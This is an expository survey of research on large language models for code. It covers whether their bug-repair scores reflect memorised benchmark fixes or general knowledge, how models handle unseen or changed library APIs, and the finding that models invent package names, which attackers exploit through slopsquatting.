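A model has memorised a fix if it can produce the fix only because its training data contained it or a close copy. If it could repair the bug without having seen either, its knowledge is general. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the fix in the data, but this costs too much for large models. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They compare a model's performance on code that was and wasn't in its training data, rewrite known bugs so that they no longer match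 the original text, or test the model on bugs that appeared after its release.

Suppose that a share s of a benchmark's bugs was in the training data, and that a model fixes a fraction a of those bugs and a fraction b of the rest. Then

score = s·a + (1 − s)·b,

and contamination has inflated the score by s(a − b), compared with a benchmark of equally hard new bugs. If s is 0.6, a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, the model scores 42%, of which 12 points are inflation. The words "equally hard" cause most of the trouble in practice, because bugs that are in the training data tend to differ from other bugs in more than their exposure.

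### Codex on simple Java bugs

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tested how often models repeat known mistakes. From 63,923 single-statement fixes in ManySStuBs4J, they removed duplicates and any fixes that came with other changes to the file, because those changes might have favoured the buggy or the fixed version. This left 16,899 bugs. For each one, they gave a model the code before the faulty statement, had it write the next 64 tokens, and checked whether the output contained the original bug or the developer's fix.

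The evaluation covered two API versions of Codex, davinci and cushman, and two families of open models. The table shows both Codex versions and the largest model from each open family.

| Model | Wrote the known bug | Wrote the known fix | Wrote neither | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex davinci | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |
| Codex cushman | 3,775 | 1,833 | 11,291 | 2.06 |
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion parameters | 3,924 | 2,096 | 10,879 | 1.87 |
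| CodeGen, 16 billion parameters | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |

Codex wrote the known bug about twice as often as the known fix. Still, its davinci model wrote the fix in 2,267 places where a programmer had made a mistake, so it would have avoided 13.41% of these bugs. Matching completions to the known bug or fix missed some equivalent answers. Jesse and colleagues read 401 of davinci's unmatched completions and judged 19 to be fixes in another form and 14 to be bugs. If those rates hold for all unmatched completions, the ratio of bugs to fixes falls from 1.96 to about 1.75.

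The dataset contains only places where a programmer got a statement wrong, and bugs of this kind occur about once in 1,600 lines, so the ratio doesn't mean that two thirds of Codex's code was faulty. A model that has learned to write as programmers do will often make the same mistake in the same place, whether or not that particular bug was in its training data.

Some evidence suggests memorisation. The bugs Codex reproduced had taken developers a median of 265 commits to fix, compared with 106 for those where Codex wrote the fix. A bug that survives longer has more chances to enter the training data, but it may also survive because it looks natural, which would make both reviewers and models more likely to accept it. Developers had fixed every bug in the set by February 2019, and OpenAI collected Codex's data in 2020 or later, so Jesse and colleagues expected any version in the training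 data to be the fixed one. But copies of a project can keep a bug long after the original is fixed, and the researchers couldn't check because OpenAI had not released the data.

### The effect of comments

Jesse and colleagues also tried placing a comment above the missing statement. A separate model wrote the comment from the nearby code. They compared this with more direct prompts, which hinted at the location of a bug or gave the bug and its fix. These are the results for davinci:

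| Addition to the prompt | Known bug | Known fix | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| Comment written from the fixed code | 5,329 | 5,149 | 1.03 |
| Comment written from the faulty code | 6,072 | 3,880 | 1.56 |
| Hint that there is a bug | 6,228 | 4,814 | 1.29 |
| The bug and its fix | 6,565 | 6,055 | 1.08 |

A comment written from the fixed code more than doubled the number of fixes, but the model that wrote it had the fixed statement as input, so the comment may have revealed the fix. Anything revealed by a comment written from the faulty code would favour the bug, yet such comments still raised the number of fixes by 71%, so some of the benefit must have come from stating what the code was for. With PolyCoder and CodeGen, however, comments from faulty code made the ratio of bugs to fixes worse. A developer who knows what a line should do, but not how it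 will go wrong, would probably get a benefit between those of the two kinds of comment.

Codex was also prone to copying. Even when the prompt contained the bug and its fix, it wrote the bug slightly more often.

### Checking what was in the training data

Answering Jesse and colleagues' question about exposure requires a model with public training data. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used three sizes of StarCoder2, an open model trained on The Stack v2, and two other models trained partly on that collection. They reused the 16,899 bugs and checked which versions the collection contained.

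Searching 68 terabytes of code for every statement would be slow, so the study used Data Portraits, a tool that stores a compact fingerprint of a collection as a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. The tool ignores spaces and line breaks and cuts each file into consecutive blocks of 50 characters. Hash functions map each block to a few positions in the row, and the tool sets the bits there to one. To look up a piece of code, it hashes every run of 50 characters in that code and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any bit is zero, the filter never stored that run; if all are one, it almost certainly did, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

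A block starts only every 50 characters, so a search could miss a short query that falls across the boundary between two blocks. A query must have at least 50 + 50 − 1 = 99 characters to guarantee that it contains a whole block. Most single statements are shorter, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues added surrounding code on both sides to reach 99.

| Version in the training data | Pairs | Share | Average commits before the fix |
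|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |

These counts may contain errors that the false-alarm rate doesn't measure. A match covers only 50 of the 99 characters, and a bug often differs from its fix by only a few. If the matching block misses those few, both versions count as seen even if the collection held only one. Code counts as unseen if the collection held only a copy with renamed variables. The groups also contain different kinds of bug. Bugs in the bug-only group lasted about three times as long as those in the neither group, so a difference between the groups may not be due to exposure.

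### Scoring a bug against its fix

Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens of the bug and of the fix, after the same preceding code. Their study reduced each version's token probabilities to a single score in several ways. One score was perplexity, which is e raised to the mean entropy. Xia and colleagues used mean entropy as one of their two measures for ranking patches. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options at each token, so a lower value is better. The study by Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the lowest token probability in each version, for which a higher value is better, as well as the highest token probability, the arithmetic mean, and the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequal the probabilities are.

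For example, a developer might correct `size = count + 1;` to `size = count - 1;`. Here are some made-up probabilities:

| Version | `size` | `=` | `count` | `+` or `-` | `1` | `;` | Lowest | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Fix | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.32 |

The buggy version has lower perplexity than the fix because the model gives `+` a higher probability than `-`. The lowest token probability is the same in both versions because the least likely token, `size`, comes before they diverge.

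For the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2, the next table gives the share of pairs in which each measure ranked the fix higher. Random ranking would score 50%.

| Measure | Only the fix seen | Only the bug seen | Both seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 68% | 78% | 73% | 76% |
| Highest token probability | 58% | 70% | 65% | 63% |
| Perplexity | 62% | 44% | 51% | 57% |
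| Arithmetic mean | 60% | 38% | 49% | 54% |
| Gini coefficient | 60% | 40% | 48% | 54% |

Perplexity is lower for whichever version the model has seen, the bug or the fix, as one would expect if exposure matters. On unseen pairs, it is lower for the fix 57% of the time, which is a weak sign of general knowledge. The figure for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, was similar at 56%.

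Al-Kaswan and colleagues report an exception for Mellum, a JetBrains model that, measured by perplexity, seemed to prefer the fix even when only the bug was in the data. This is probably a copying error. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is exactly one divided by perplexity, so the two must rank every pair the same way. But measured by geometric mean, Mellum switched to preferring the bug, and its perplexity figures are identical to those in another of the paper's tables.

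### Why the lowest probability favours fixes

In every group, the lowest token probability was usually higher for the fix than for the bug. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that this measure reflects something fundamental about correct code. If so, it would be the study's best evidence that models know fixes they haven't seen. But it favoured the fix more often when the model had seen only the bug (78%) than when it had seen only the fix (68%), which neither memory nor knowledge would obviously explain.

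Length could explain part of the result. Every extra token is another chance of a low probability, so the measure tends to penalise the longer version, and the fix was longer in 59% of the fix-only pairs and 48% of the bug-only pairs. Length is not the whole explanation, because longer versions should also have higher maximum probabilities, yet the highest token probability moved in the same direction, from 58% to 70%. The bug-only group also contains the longest-lived bugs, which may differ from the others in ways that affect the score.

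Ties are a bigger concern because, as in the `size` example, the bug and the fix often begin with the same tokens, which have identical probabilities in both versions. If the least likely token in each version is one of these, the two versions tie. The published shares add up to 100%, so ties must have counted for one side or the other, but the paper doesn't specify which. If half the pairs were ties and all of them counted for the fix, the measure would favour the fix in 75% of pairs even if the others split evenly. Reporting ties separately would settle the matter, but until then the 57% from perplexity is a safer estimate of what the model knew about unseen fixes.

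### What the models wrote

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also had each model write five completions for every bug. Every model reproduced the bug more often than the fix in every exposure group. They did so most often when only the bug was in the training data and least often when neither version was. Exposure to the fix alone raised the number of fixes modestly for StarCoder2 and hardly at all for SmolLM3. The results barely changed between the versions of StarCoder2 with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters.

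The study concludes that a model can "know" that the fix is more probable and still write the bug because of how it samples its output. A simpler explanation is that the models may have given the bug a higher probability. The chance that a model writes a particular statement is roughly the product of the statement's token probabilities. In the `size` example, the bug is three times as likely as the fix, although their lowest token probabilities are equal. None of the study's measures is this product, which ranks code as sum entropy does and so works against longer fixes.

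Memorising individual bugs can't explain why the models preferred bugs that were absent from their training data, but it seems to have strengthened the preference, since they wrote a bug most often when they had seen it. When the fix changed an operator, the models scored the fix higher regardless of what they had seen, but when it changed a number, their scores shifted towards whichever version was in the data. This makes sense because the surrounding code often implies the right operator but seldom implies whether a timeout should be 30 or 60 seconds, so a model usually has to have seen the right constant.

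### Completing code is a different task from repairing it

These two studies tested code completion, where the model isn't told that a programmer made a mistake, has no failing test and doesn't see the code after the gap. Repair tools usually supply some of this information and allow many attempts. With the extra information and many attempts, Codex fixed 62% of the one-line bugs in Xia and colleagues' study. Jesse and colleagues found the same effect on a small scale. Hinting in the prompt that there was a bug more than doubled the number of fixes.

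The completion results are therefore better evidence of how a coding assistant might spread known bugs than of how well it could repair them. For repair, they give a lower bound on what a model knows. Neither study used repair prompts, so it is still unknown whether exposure has the same effect when the model receives a failing test.

### Traces of Defects4J in the training data

Defects4J has been public since 2014, and its bugs come from popular Java projects. In *BloomAPR*, Ma, Shin and colleagues (2026) found Defects4J projects in StarCoder2's training data. They also asked five models with undisclosed training data about particular bugs, with web access switched off. The models could often recall what had caused a failure and complete the fix from very little code. One example was a bug from Apache Commons Compress, a library for handling archive files.

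*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Ramos and colleagues that compared how well models predict different sets of Java code. Several models predicted code from Defects4J much better than code from newer repositories, which suggests they had trained on it. Better prediction alone doesn't prove this, since old, well-maintained projects may contain more conventional code.

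### Rewriting the bugs

Another way to test for memorisation is to rewrite buggy code without changing its behaviour. De Koning and colleagues renamed functions, parameters and variables to natural synonyms, turned `for` loops into `while` loops and swapped the branches of conditions, among other changes. They prompted each of seven models ten times with the original function and ten times with the rewritten one, including a failing test each time. A prompt succeeded if it produced at least one plausible patch. The table gives the average success rate on bugs each model had solved at least once in their original form.

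| Benchmark | Model | Bugs counted | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| Defects4J | Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% |
| Defects4J | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% |
| Defects4J | Mistral (7 billion) | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% |
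| Defects4J | StarCoder2 (7 billion) | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% |
| GitBug-Java | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o mini | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% |

The rule for choosing bugs exaggerates the drop. A model that fixes a certain bug 5% of the time has a 40% chance of fixing it at least once in ten prompts, and when it does, its average observed rate is 12.5%. Ten more prompts with exactly the same code would bring the average back to 5%, an apparent loss of 7.5 percentage points. This effect could explain all of StarCoder2's fall from 13.9% to 6.1%. It is small for bugs that a model nearly always fixes, so the results for Claude and GPT-4o are more trustworthy. Some drops on individual bugs are too large to be chance. Claude fixed one bug in the HTML library jsoup in all ten attempts before the rewriting and in none after it.

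GitBug-Java serves as a control because its bugs date from January to October 2023 and had little time to spread before the models' training data ended in late 2023. On these bugs, the same rewriting did not lower the scores of Claude and GPT-4o on average. This suggests that their lower scores on rewritten Defects4J bugs are at least partly due to memorisation, not just a general weakness with unusual code. However, the control is small, and GPT-4o mini lost 8.7 points on its 15 bugs, though the drop was not statistically significant.

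De Koning and colleagues sorted the Defects4J bugs by how predictable each of the four open models found the original file. Scores dropped most for the most predictable files, which also suggests memorisation. Among the more predictable half, the correlation between predictability and the drop in score was 0.30 for Gemma, 0.22 for Mistral and 0.17 for Llama. These correlations are weak to moderate, and models may solve familiar bugs more often, which leaves their scores more room to fall.

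Ma and colleagues found much larger drops with harsher changes. They tested six models on 217 bugs, running each model in two repair tools that return test results to it so it can try again. The table gives the range of results across the 12 combinations of model and tool.

| Version of the bugs | Bugs with a plausible patch |
|---|---|
| Original Defects4J code | 54–83% |
| Functions and variables renamed to meaningless codes | 22–58% |
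| Functions and variables renamed to other words | 28–56% |
| Similar bugs in new, small programs | 72–94% |
| Bugs with the same cause, planted in other real projects | 3–23% |

Although the renamed code behaves as before, the drop can't be attributed to memorisation alone, because good names also help a model that has never seen the program and some of the new names were misleading. Models had seen neither set of bugs in the last two rows during training, yet they did better on the small programs than on Defects4J and far worse on the real projects. Difficulty therefore has a large effect on scores, and a low score on new bugs doesn't measure how much a model had memorised.

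### How repair tools change the drop

Defects4J-Trans, released in October 2024, is a rewritten version of 483 Defects4J bugs. *CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests three systems on both versions, all using DeepSeek-V3, whose training data ended before Defects4J-Trans was released. The paper's own tool, CausalRepair, traces which statements influenced the failed check when the test ran and gives the model only those statements. ReinFix, an earlier tool, collects related definitions and repair patterns. The third system is DeepSeek-V3 alone.

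| System | Correct fixes, Defects4J | Correct fixes, Defects4J-Trans | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRepair | 313 | 289 | 8% |
| ReinFix | 236 | 200 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 146 or 157 | 97 | 34% or 38% |

(The paper gives two totals for DeepSeek-V3 alone on the original bugs.)

All three systems used the same model, so any fixes it had memorised were available to all of them. The plain model lost about a third of its fixes, while CausalRepair lost a twelfth. The model evidently depends less on how familiar the code looks when a tool supplies good evidence about why a program fails. Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that memorisation is unlikely to be the sole reason for CausalRepair's success.

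Some of the 289 fixes may still be contaminated. Defects4J-Trans is newer than the model, but the underlying bugs are old, and a model that has memorised how a date-formatting method should work can apply that to a version with different variable names. Rewriting the code therefore removes some of the benefit of memorisation and may also remove some of the benefit of legitimate cues, so the size of the drop doesn't bound either one.

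### Bugs newer than the model

A bug that arose after a model's release can't have had its fix in the training data. HumanEval-Java's bugs were new, but the correct Python solutions behind them were already public, so models may have seen those solutions in training. *BRIEF* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 41 Java bugs that appeared after the release of DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025. Its tool, also called BRIEF, writes a repair plan from the documentation, failing tests and code, checks the plan against that evidence and passes it to an existing repair tool. The study tested it with ReinFix and with RepairAgent, which lets a model investigate the project step by step.

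| System, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Correct fixes, Defects4J (835 bugs) | Correct fixes, newer bugs (41) |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 66 (8%) | 5 (12%) |
| RepairAgent with BRIEF | 204 (24%) | 8 (20%) |
| ReinFix | 192 (23%) | 13 (32%) |
| ReinFix with BRIEF | 309 (37%) | 16 (39%) |

Three of the four systems fixed a larger share of the new bugs than of Defects4J. The new bugs don't look especially easy, since 34 of the 41 needed changes to more than one line and 11 needed changes to several files. These results are the best evidence here that current tools can repair bugs whose fixes their models have never seen. But with only 41 bugs, the margin of error on ReinFix's 32% is about 14 points either way, so the Defects4J scores could still be moderately inflated.

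Su and colleagues conclude that leakage has little effect on BRIEF's gains, but their data support this only loosely. BRIEF tripled RepairAgent's fixes on Defects4J but multiplied them by 1.6 on the new bugs. For ReinFix, the factors were 1.6 and 1.2. With BRIEF, each tool fixed three more of the new bugs.

Post-release benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Su and colleagues also ran an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, on Defects4J, but at the time there was no benchmark of Java bugs newer than that model. GitBug-Java has the same problem. Wu and colleagues report that CausalRepair fixed 73 of the benchmark's 132 single-function bugs with DeepSeek-V3, but that model came out in late 2024 and could have trained on fixes from 2023.

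### Whether newer models leak less

Leakage may be mainly a problem of older models, because developers now know about contamination and can filter benchmarks out of their training data. The rewriting results seem to support this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o lost 4 to 5 points on Defects4J while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 16.

Recall tests, however, suggest that recent models have memorised some benchmark material. Ma and colleagues tested older models alongside three released in 2026 (GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3-Coder). Given part of a Defects4J function, the three newer models rebuilt the whole function and explained the bug fairly completely, in several cases more fully than the older models did. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce some of the original material. Filtering this material out of training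 data is difficult because fixes and tests from benchmarks also appear in blogs, papers and copied repositories, as De Koning and colleagues point out.

These findings are compatible if seeing more of a benchmark doesn't always inflate a model's score more. In the formula s(a − b), newer models may well have a larger s, because they train on more data, including more recent data. But a stronger model can also fix more bugs that it has never seen, which raises b and shrinks a − b. Strong models might therefore remember more of a benchmark but gain less from it. The small losses of Claude and GPT-4o under rewriting fit this account, and they don't show that the models had seen less of Defects4J.

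### Whether imperfect scores rule out memorisation

A low score can look like proof that a model hasn't memorised a benchmark. Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026), in *ASAD*, report that several models fixed only 6.8 to 10.7% of Defects4J bugs with a single plain prompt. Their system, which assigns more model instances to harder bugs, raised this to between 22.1 and 32.5%. The argument is that models that had memorised the benchmark would have fixed nearly all of the bugs.

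Training on a benchmark's projects doesn't mean a model will reproduce their fixes. StarCoder2's training data contained Defects4J projects, and in Ma and colleagues' tests it reproduced the developer's exact fix more often than any other model, but its best rate was only 23%. A model doesn't retain everything it trains on, the data may contain the faulty version without the fix, and the prompt may not resemble the original text closely enough to elicit the fix. An exact match doesn't prove memorisation either, since many one-line bugs have an obvious repair that competent programmers would write the same way.

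A low score limits how much memorisation can have contributed, because the inflation s(a − b) can't exceed the score itself. If a model fixes 8% of the bugs, contamination can account for at most 8 percentage points. But the model could have recalled all of those fixes, and finding out would require checking each one against the training data. Outsiders can do this only for models whose data are public, such as StarCoder2.

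## Missing and outdated programming knowledge in code models

Even when a model works out a fix, it depends on facts about the surrounding code, such as what a project's helper functions do and which arguments a library accepts. Its public training code can't contain all of these facts, and some that it does contain go out of date. Developers can add or correct these facts in a model in several ways, but none is as reliable as editing a database entry.

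### Projects the model has never seen

Most companies keep their code private, so a model can't have stored facts about it. Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, imitated this with JavaScript functions from CodeSearchNet. They asked CodeT5 and Codex to write functions from their descriptions, and grouped the test functions by project, organisation and folder. They gave Codex a bare instruction, up to eight examples from elsewhere, or up to eight from the same group as the test function. They fine-tuned CodeT5 on 32 examples, either from elsewhere or from the same group. They scored the output with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely it resembles the original function in text, syntax and data flow.

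| Grouped by | Codex, instruction only | Codex, examples from elsewhere | Codex, examples from the same group | CodeT5, examples from elsewhere | CodeT5, examples from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 5.7 | 17.5 | 24.6 | 14.7 | 18.6 |
| Organisation | 5.8 | 16.8 | 23.9 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Folder | 5.5 | 16.8 | 25.7 | 15.2 | 16.1 |

Codex gained 12 points from examples unrelated to the project, which could only have shown it what kind of answer to give. It gained another 7 when the examples came from the same project, so knowledge of the project also helps. More than half of the increase from 5.7 to 24.6 therefore did not come from supplying missing facts.

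Some of the other 7 points may reflect coding style. When Arakelyan and colleagues instead fine-tuned CodeT5 on the most similar functions they could find in other projects, it sometimes beat versions trained on 32 examples from the test project, even though code from other projects can't provide information about the test project's own helper functions.

Like BLEU, CodeBLEU doesn't test whether the code works. The models may also have already seen some of the projects, since CodeT5's pre-training data included CodeSearchNet and Codex's may have too.

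### Adding a private library

A cleaner test requires libraries newer than the models. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used ndonnx, which builds numerical models, and numba-cuda, which runs Python on graphics chips. Both Python libraries first appeared in 2024. They wrote 169 problems for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda, with about nine tests per problem, and compared three ways of supplying the missing knowledge.

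The first method was ordinary retrieval, in which a search program picks ten functions from the library's documentation and adds their descriptions to the prompt. The second skipped the search and gave the model the full specification of every function the solution needs. The third fine-tuned the model on exercises and solutions that it had written from the specifications, keeping only those that passed automatic checks. The table shows how often a single answer passed the tests.

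| Library | Model | No help | Retrieval | Exact specifications | Training | Training and exact specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ndonnx | DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion parameters) | 20.4% | 15.0% | 38.1% | 48.2% | 55.4% |
| ndonnx | Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion) | 23.4% | 28.4% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 56.4% |
| ndonnx | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 15.9% | 15.7% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| numba-cuda | DeepSeek-Coder | 10.6% | 8.1% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
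| numba-cuda | Qwen2.5-Coder | 16.0% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| numba-cuda | Llama 3.1 | 8.1% | 6.8% | 13.1% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

The scores without help are above zero because ordinary Python can solve some of the problems. Retrieval helped little because it found only 23% of the functions needed for ndonnx and 4% of those needed for numba-cuda.

Exact specifications helped much more but still left most problems unsolved. In one problem, the model had to multiply every element of an array by a number. The specification said that `ndonnx.multiply` needs at least one input of the library's own array type, and the prompt also described `asarray`, which makes the conversion. DeepSeek-Coder wrote:

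```python
def apply_gain(x, gain):
    return ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)
```

This stops with a type error because the function never converts `x`. Larger models had similar trouble. On numba-cuda, exact specifications raised scores from 35.9% to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and from 30.0% to 39.0% for DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion).

Training beat exact specifications in five of the six comparisons, so developers can add knowledge to a model's weights. But this takes far more work than adding rows to a database. The ndonnx training set had 20,000 exercises for a library of 179 functions, about 110 per function. This training also lowered DeepSeek-Coder's score on HumanEval, which uses neither library, from 71.9% to 65.8%, although the other two models' scores barely changed.

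Adding library documentation to every prompt hurt performance more. DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score fell to 47.1% when the prompt included retrieved numba-cuda functions. Llama 3.1 tried to use a GPU for a simple check of a dictionary's keys.

### Facts that have changed

Version 0.13.0 of the Python plotting library seaborn deprecated the `bw` parameter and replaced it with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for code to draw a plot with that version. The model used `bw=1.5`, and its code failed the test.

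One benchmark has 328 problems from 26 Python libraries, each written for a specific library version. Most of these versions came out early enough to be in the models' training data. The largest commercial models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved only 48 to 51% of the problems without help. These models had probably seen both the old and the new usage but could not reliably match the usage to the version.

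Code models are trained on code written for many versions of a library, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between them. Old usage also stays in public code for years. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites findings that developers eventually replace only 22% of calls to deprecated functions and that 37.4% of the functions GPT-3.5 suggested in one test were deprecated.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracked over 16,000 functions and methods across 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, and separated those that stayed the same from those that developers added, removed or altered. Models had to complete calls in real code, name a function from its description, and recall a function's full list of arguments. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on the unchanged functions and 86.1 on the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4, and the largest Qwen3.5 scored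 80.2 and 68.9.

The gap was largest for the most recent library versions, probably because little public code uses them yet. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models scored higher overall, but their scores fell at the same rate. Letting models reason before answering also raised scores but did not close the gap.

Telling a model which version to use made no measurable difference, but describing the required function raised its accuracy on calls by 10 to 20 points. The description helped the model retrieve a fact it had stored. The version number could help only if the model had stored facts separately by version, and the result suggests that it mostly had not.

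### Editing the weights

The most direct correction is model editing, which changes a stored fact by altering a small part of the network so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Researchers first developed it for facts about people and places. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) tried seven editing methods on three code models with about 7 billion parameters each.

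They invented changes to existing Python functions, so no model could have seen them in training. For example, `tuple` became `create_tuple`, `isinstance` took its arguments in reverse order, and `max` returned both the largest value and its position. They tested each edited model on new problems that involved the changed function and on problems that did not. The unedited baseline was 100% on both sets. The table gives the range across the three models for problems solved within five attempts.

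| Method | One edit, changed function | One edit, other problems | Many edits, changed functions | Many edits, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, which keeps corrections in a separate memory | 64–69% | 83–93% | 52–58% | 81–95% |
| FT-L, which fine-tunes a small part of the weights | 63–68% | 80–92% | 26–42% | 33–40% |
| MEMIT, which finds and rewrites the weights thought to hold the fact | 23–58% | 28–81% | 0% | 0% |

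Even these scores overstate how well the methods work, because a program can often avoid the changed function, for example by sorting a list instead of calling `max`. Chhetri and colleagues therefore looked at problems where the unedited model had used the changed function. After a GRACE edit, CodeLlama solved 41% of them, but only 13% using the new version of the function. On problems that can't be solved without the changed function, no method exceeded 20% on any model. All the scores on that set are multiples of 10%, so it may have contained only about ten problems.

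Many successive edits broke some models. After repeated edits with the PMET method, CodeQwen wrote `def` over and over. Python accepts an unbroken string such as `defdefdef` as a name, so some of this output counted as valid code.

*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) suggests that MEMIT fails because methods like it treat a fact as a single link from a question to an answer, whereas a rule about a function affects code in many settings. If `max` returned two values, for example, every program that adds to the result or compares it would have to change.

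GRACE, the most stable method, leaves the original weights unchanged and looks up corrections in an external table. Updating a model for real libraries would also require many corrections at once. Chhetri and colleagues count 200 changes to functions between versions 1.0 and 1.5 of pandas alone.

### Documentation and error messages

Developers can also leave the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt. The model then no longer has to store the fact, but it has to follow the prompt when the two disagree. Misra and colleagues compared two kinds of help. In one, a search program put up to three relevant pages of documentation in the prompt. In the other, a model whose first answer had failed received the error from a visible test and tried again. These are the shares of problems that passed a separate set of hidden tests:

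| Model | No help | Documentation | Error message and second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

Documentation added 6 to 10 points and error messages added 11 to 19. The comparison is slightly biased towards error messages, because the search found only about half of the relevant pages, while the visible test showed part of what the hidden tests would check. Still, error messages have an advantage, since they identify the incorrect call. Asking models to reason step by step without new information gave mixed results, and OpenAI's o1 dropped from 51.2% to 41.2%.

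*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly small open ones, by asking them to write an example of each of 270 changes that Python libraries made after December 2023. When the prompt contained only a short note about the change, the models tried to use the new version in 74.6% of the programs, and 42.6% of those ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.4%. Programs that did not use the update usually left out the required function (42.1%) or used the old version (16.4%).

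Asking the models to reason and to check their code against the documentation raised the share of code that ran by another 11 percentage points. Reasoning seems more useful when the prompt contains the fact the model lacks.

*ReCode* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at following an update described in its prompt, without trying to store the update itself. *CodeUpdateArena* (2024), a benchmark of invented changes to Python functions, had found that describing a change in the prompt worked much less well than one of two simple baselines, though studies of facts about people and places had found otherwise. A model trained as in *ReCode* is less a knowledge base than a tool for using outside documentation, which somebody has to keep current. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) examines the effect of retrieving code from an old state of the project.

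### Packages that do not exist

Models also make claims that were never true. Programmers install shared code by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that no registry contains. Attackers can register these names and upload malicious code for developers to install, which is called slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models nearly 40,000 programming questions each and, in November 2026, checked the packages in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4 mini) of the package references were invented. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Open models have since caught up, judging by DeepSeek V3.2's 4.8%, but the best commercial rate has hardly changed from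 GPT-4 Turbo's 3.6% in the earlier study.

Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a package in 2.34% of its answers. If errors on different questions are independent, the chance of at least one invented package in 100 answers is 1 − (1 − 0.0234)¹⁰⁰, or about 91%.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. This has rarely happened so far, as only about 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months. However, at least 23 names the models suggested had hosted malware, which the registries later removed.

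Models probably make up package names much as CodeBERT guessed function names, by combining familiar parts. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages* describes models joining pieces such as "graph" and "orm", mostly when a task called for several unfamiliar libraries. Models invent functions in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested three small models and found that, without help, 26% of their ndonnx calls named functions that don't exist. Exact specifications cut this to 1.6%, and training cut it to 4.3%.

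Measurement errors have inflated counts of invented packages. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point out that modules built into a language, such as Python's `json`, are absent from the registries, so a simple lookup counts them as invented. This error raised Python rates by up to 9.4 points. Churilov's earlier counts wrongly included correct import statements for packages whose module has a different name, and fixing such problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

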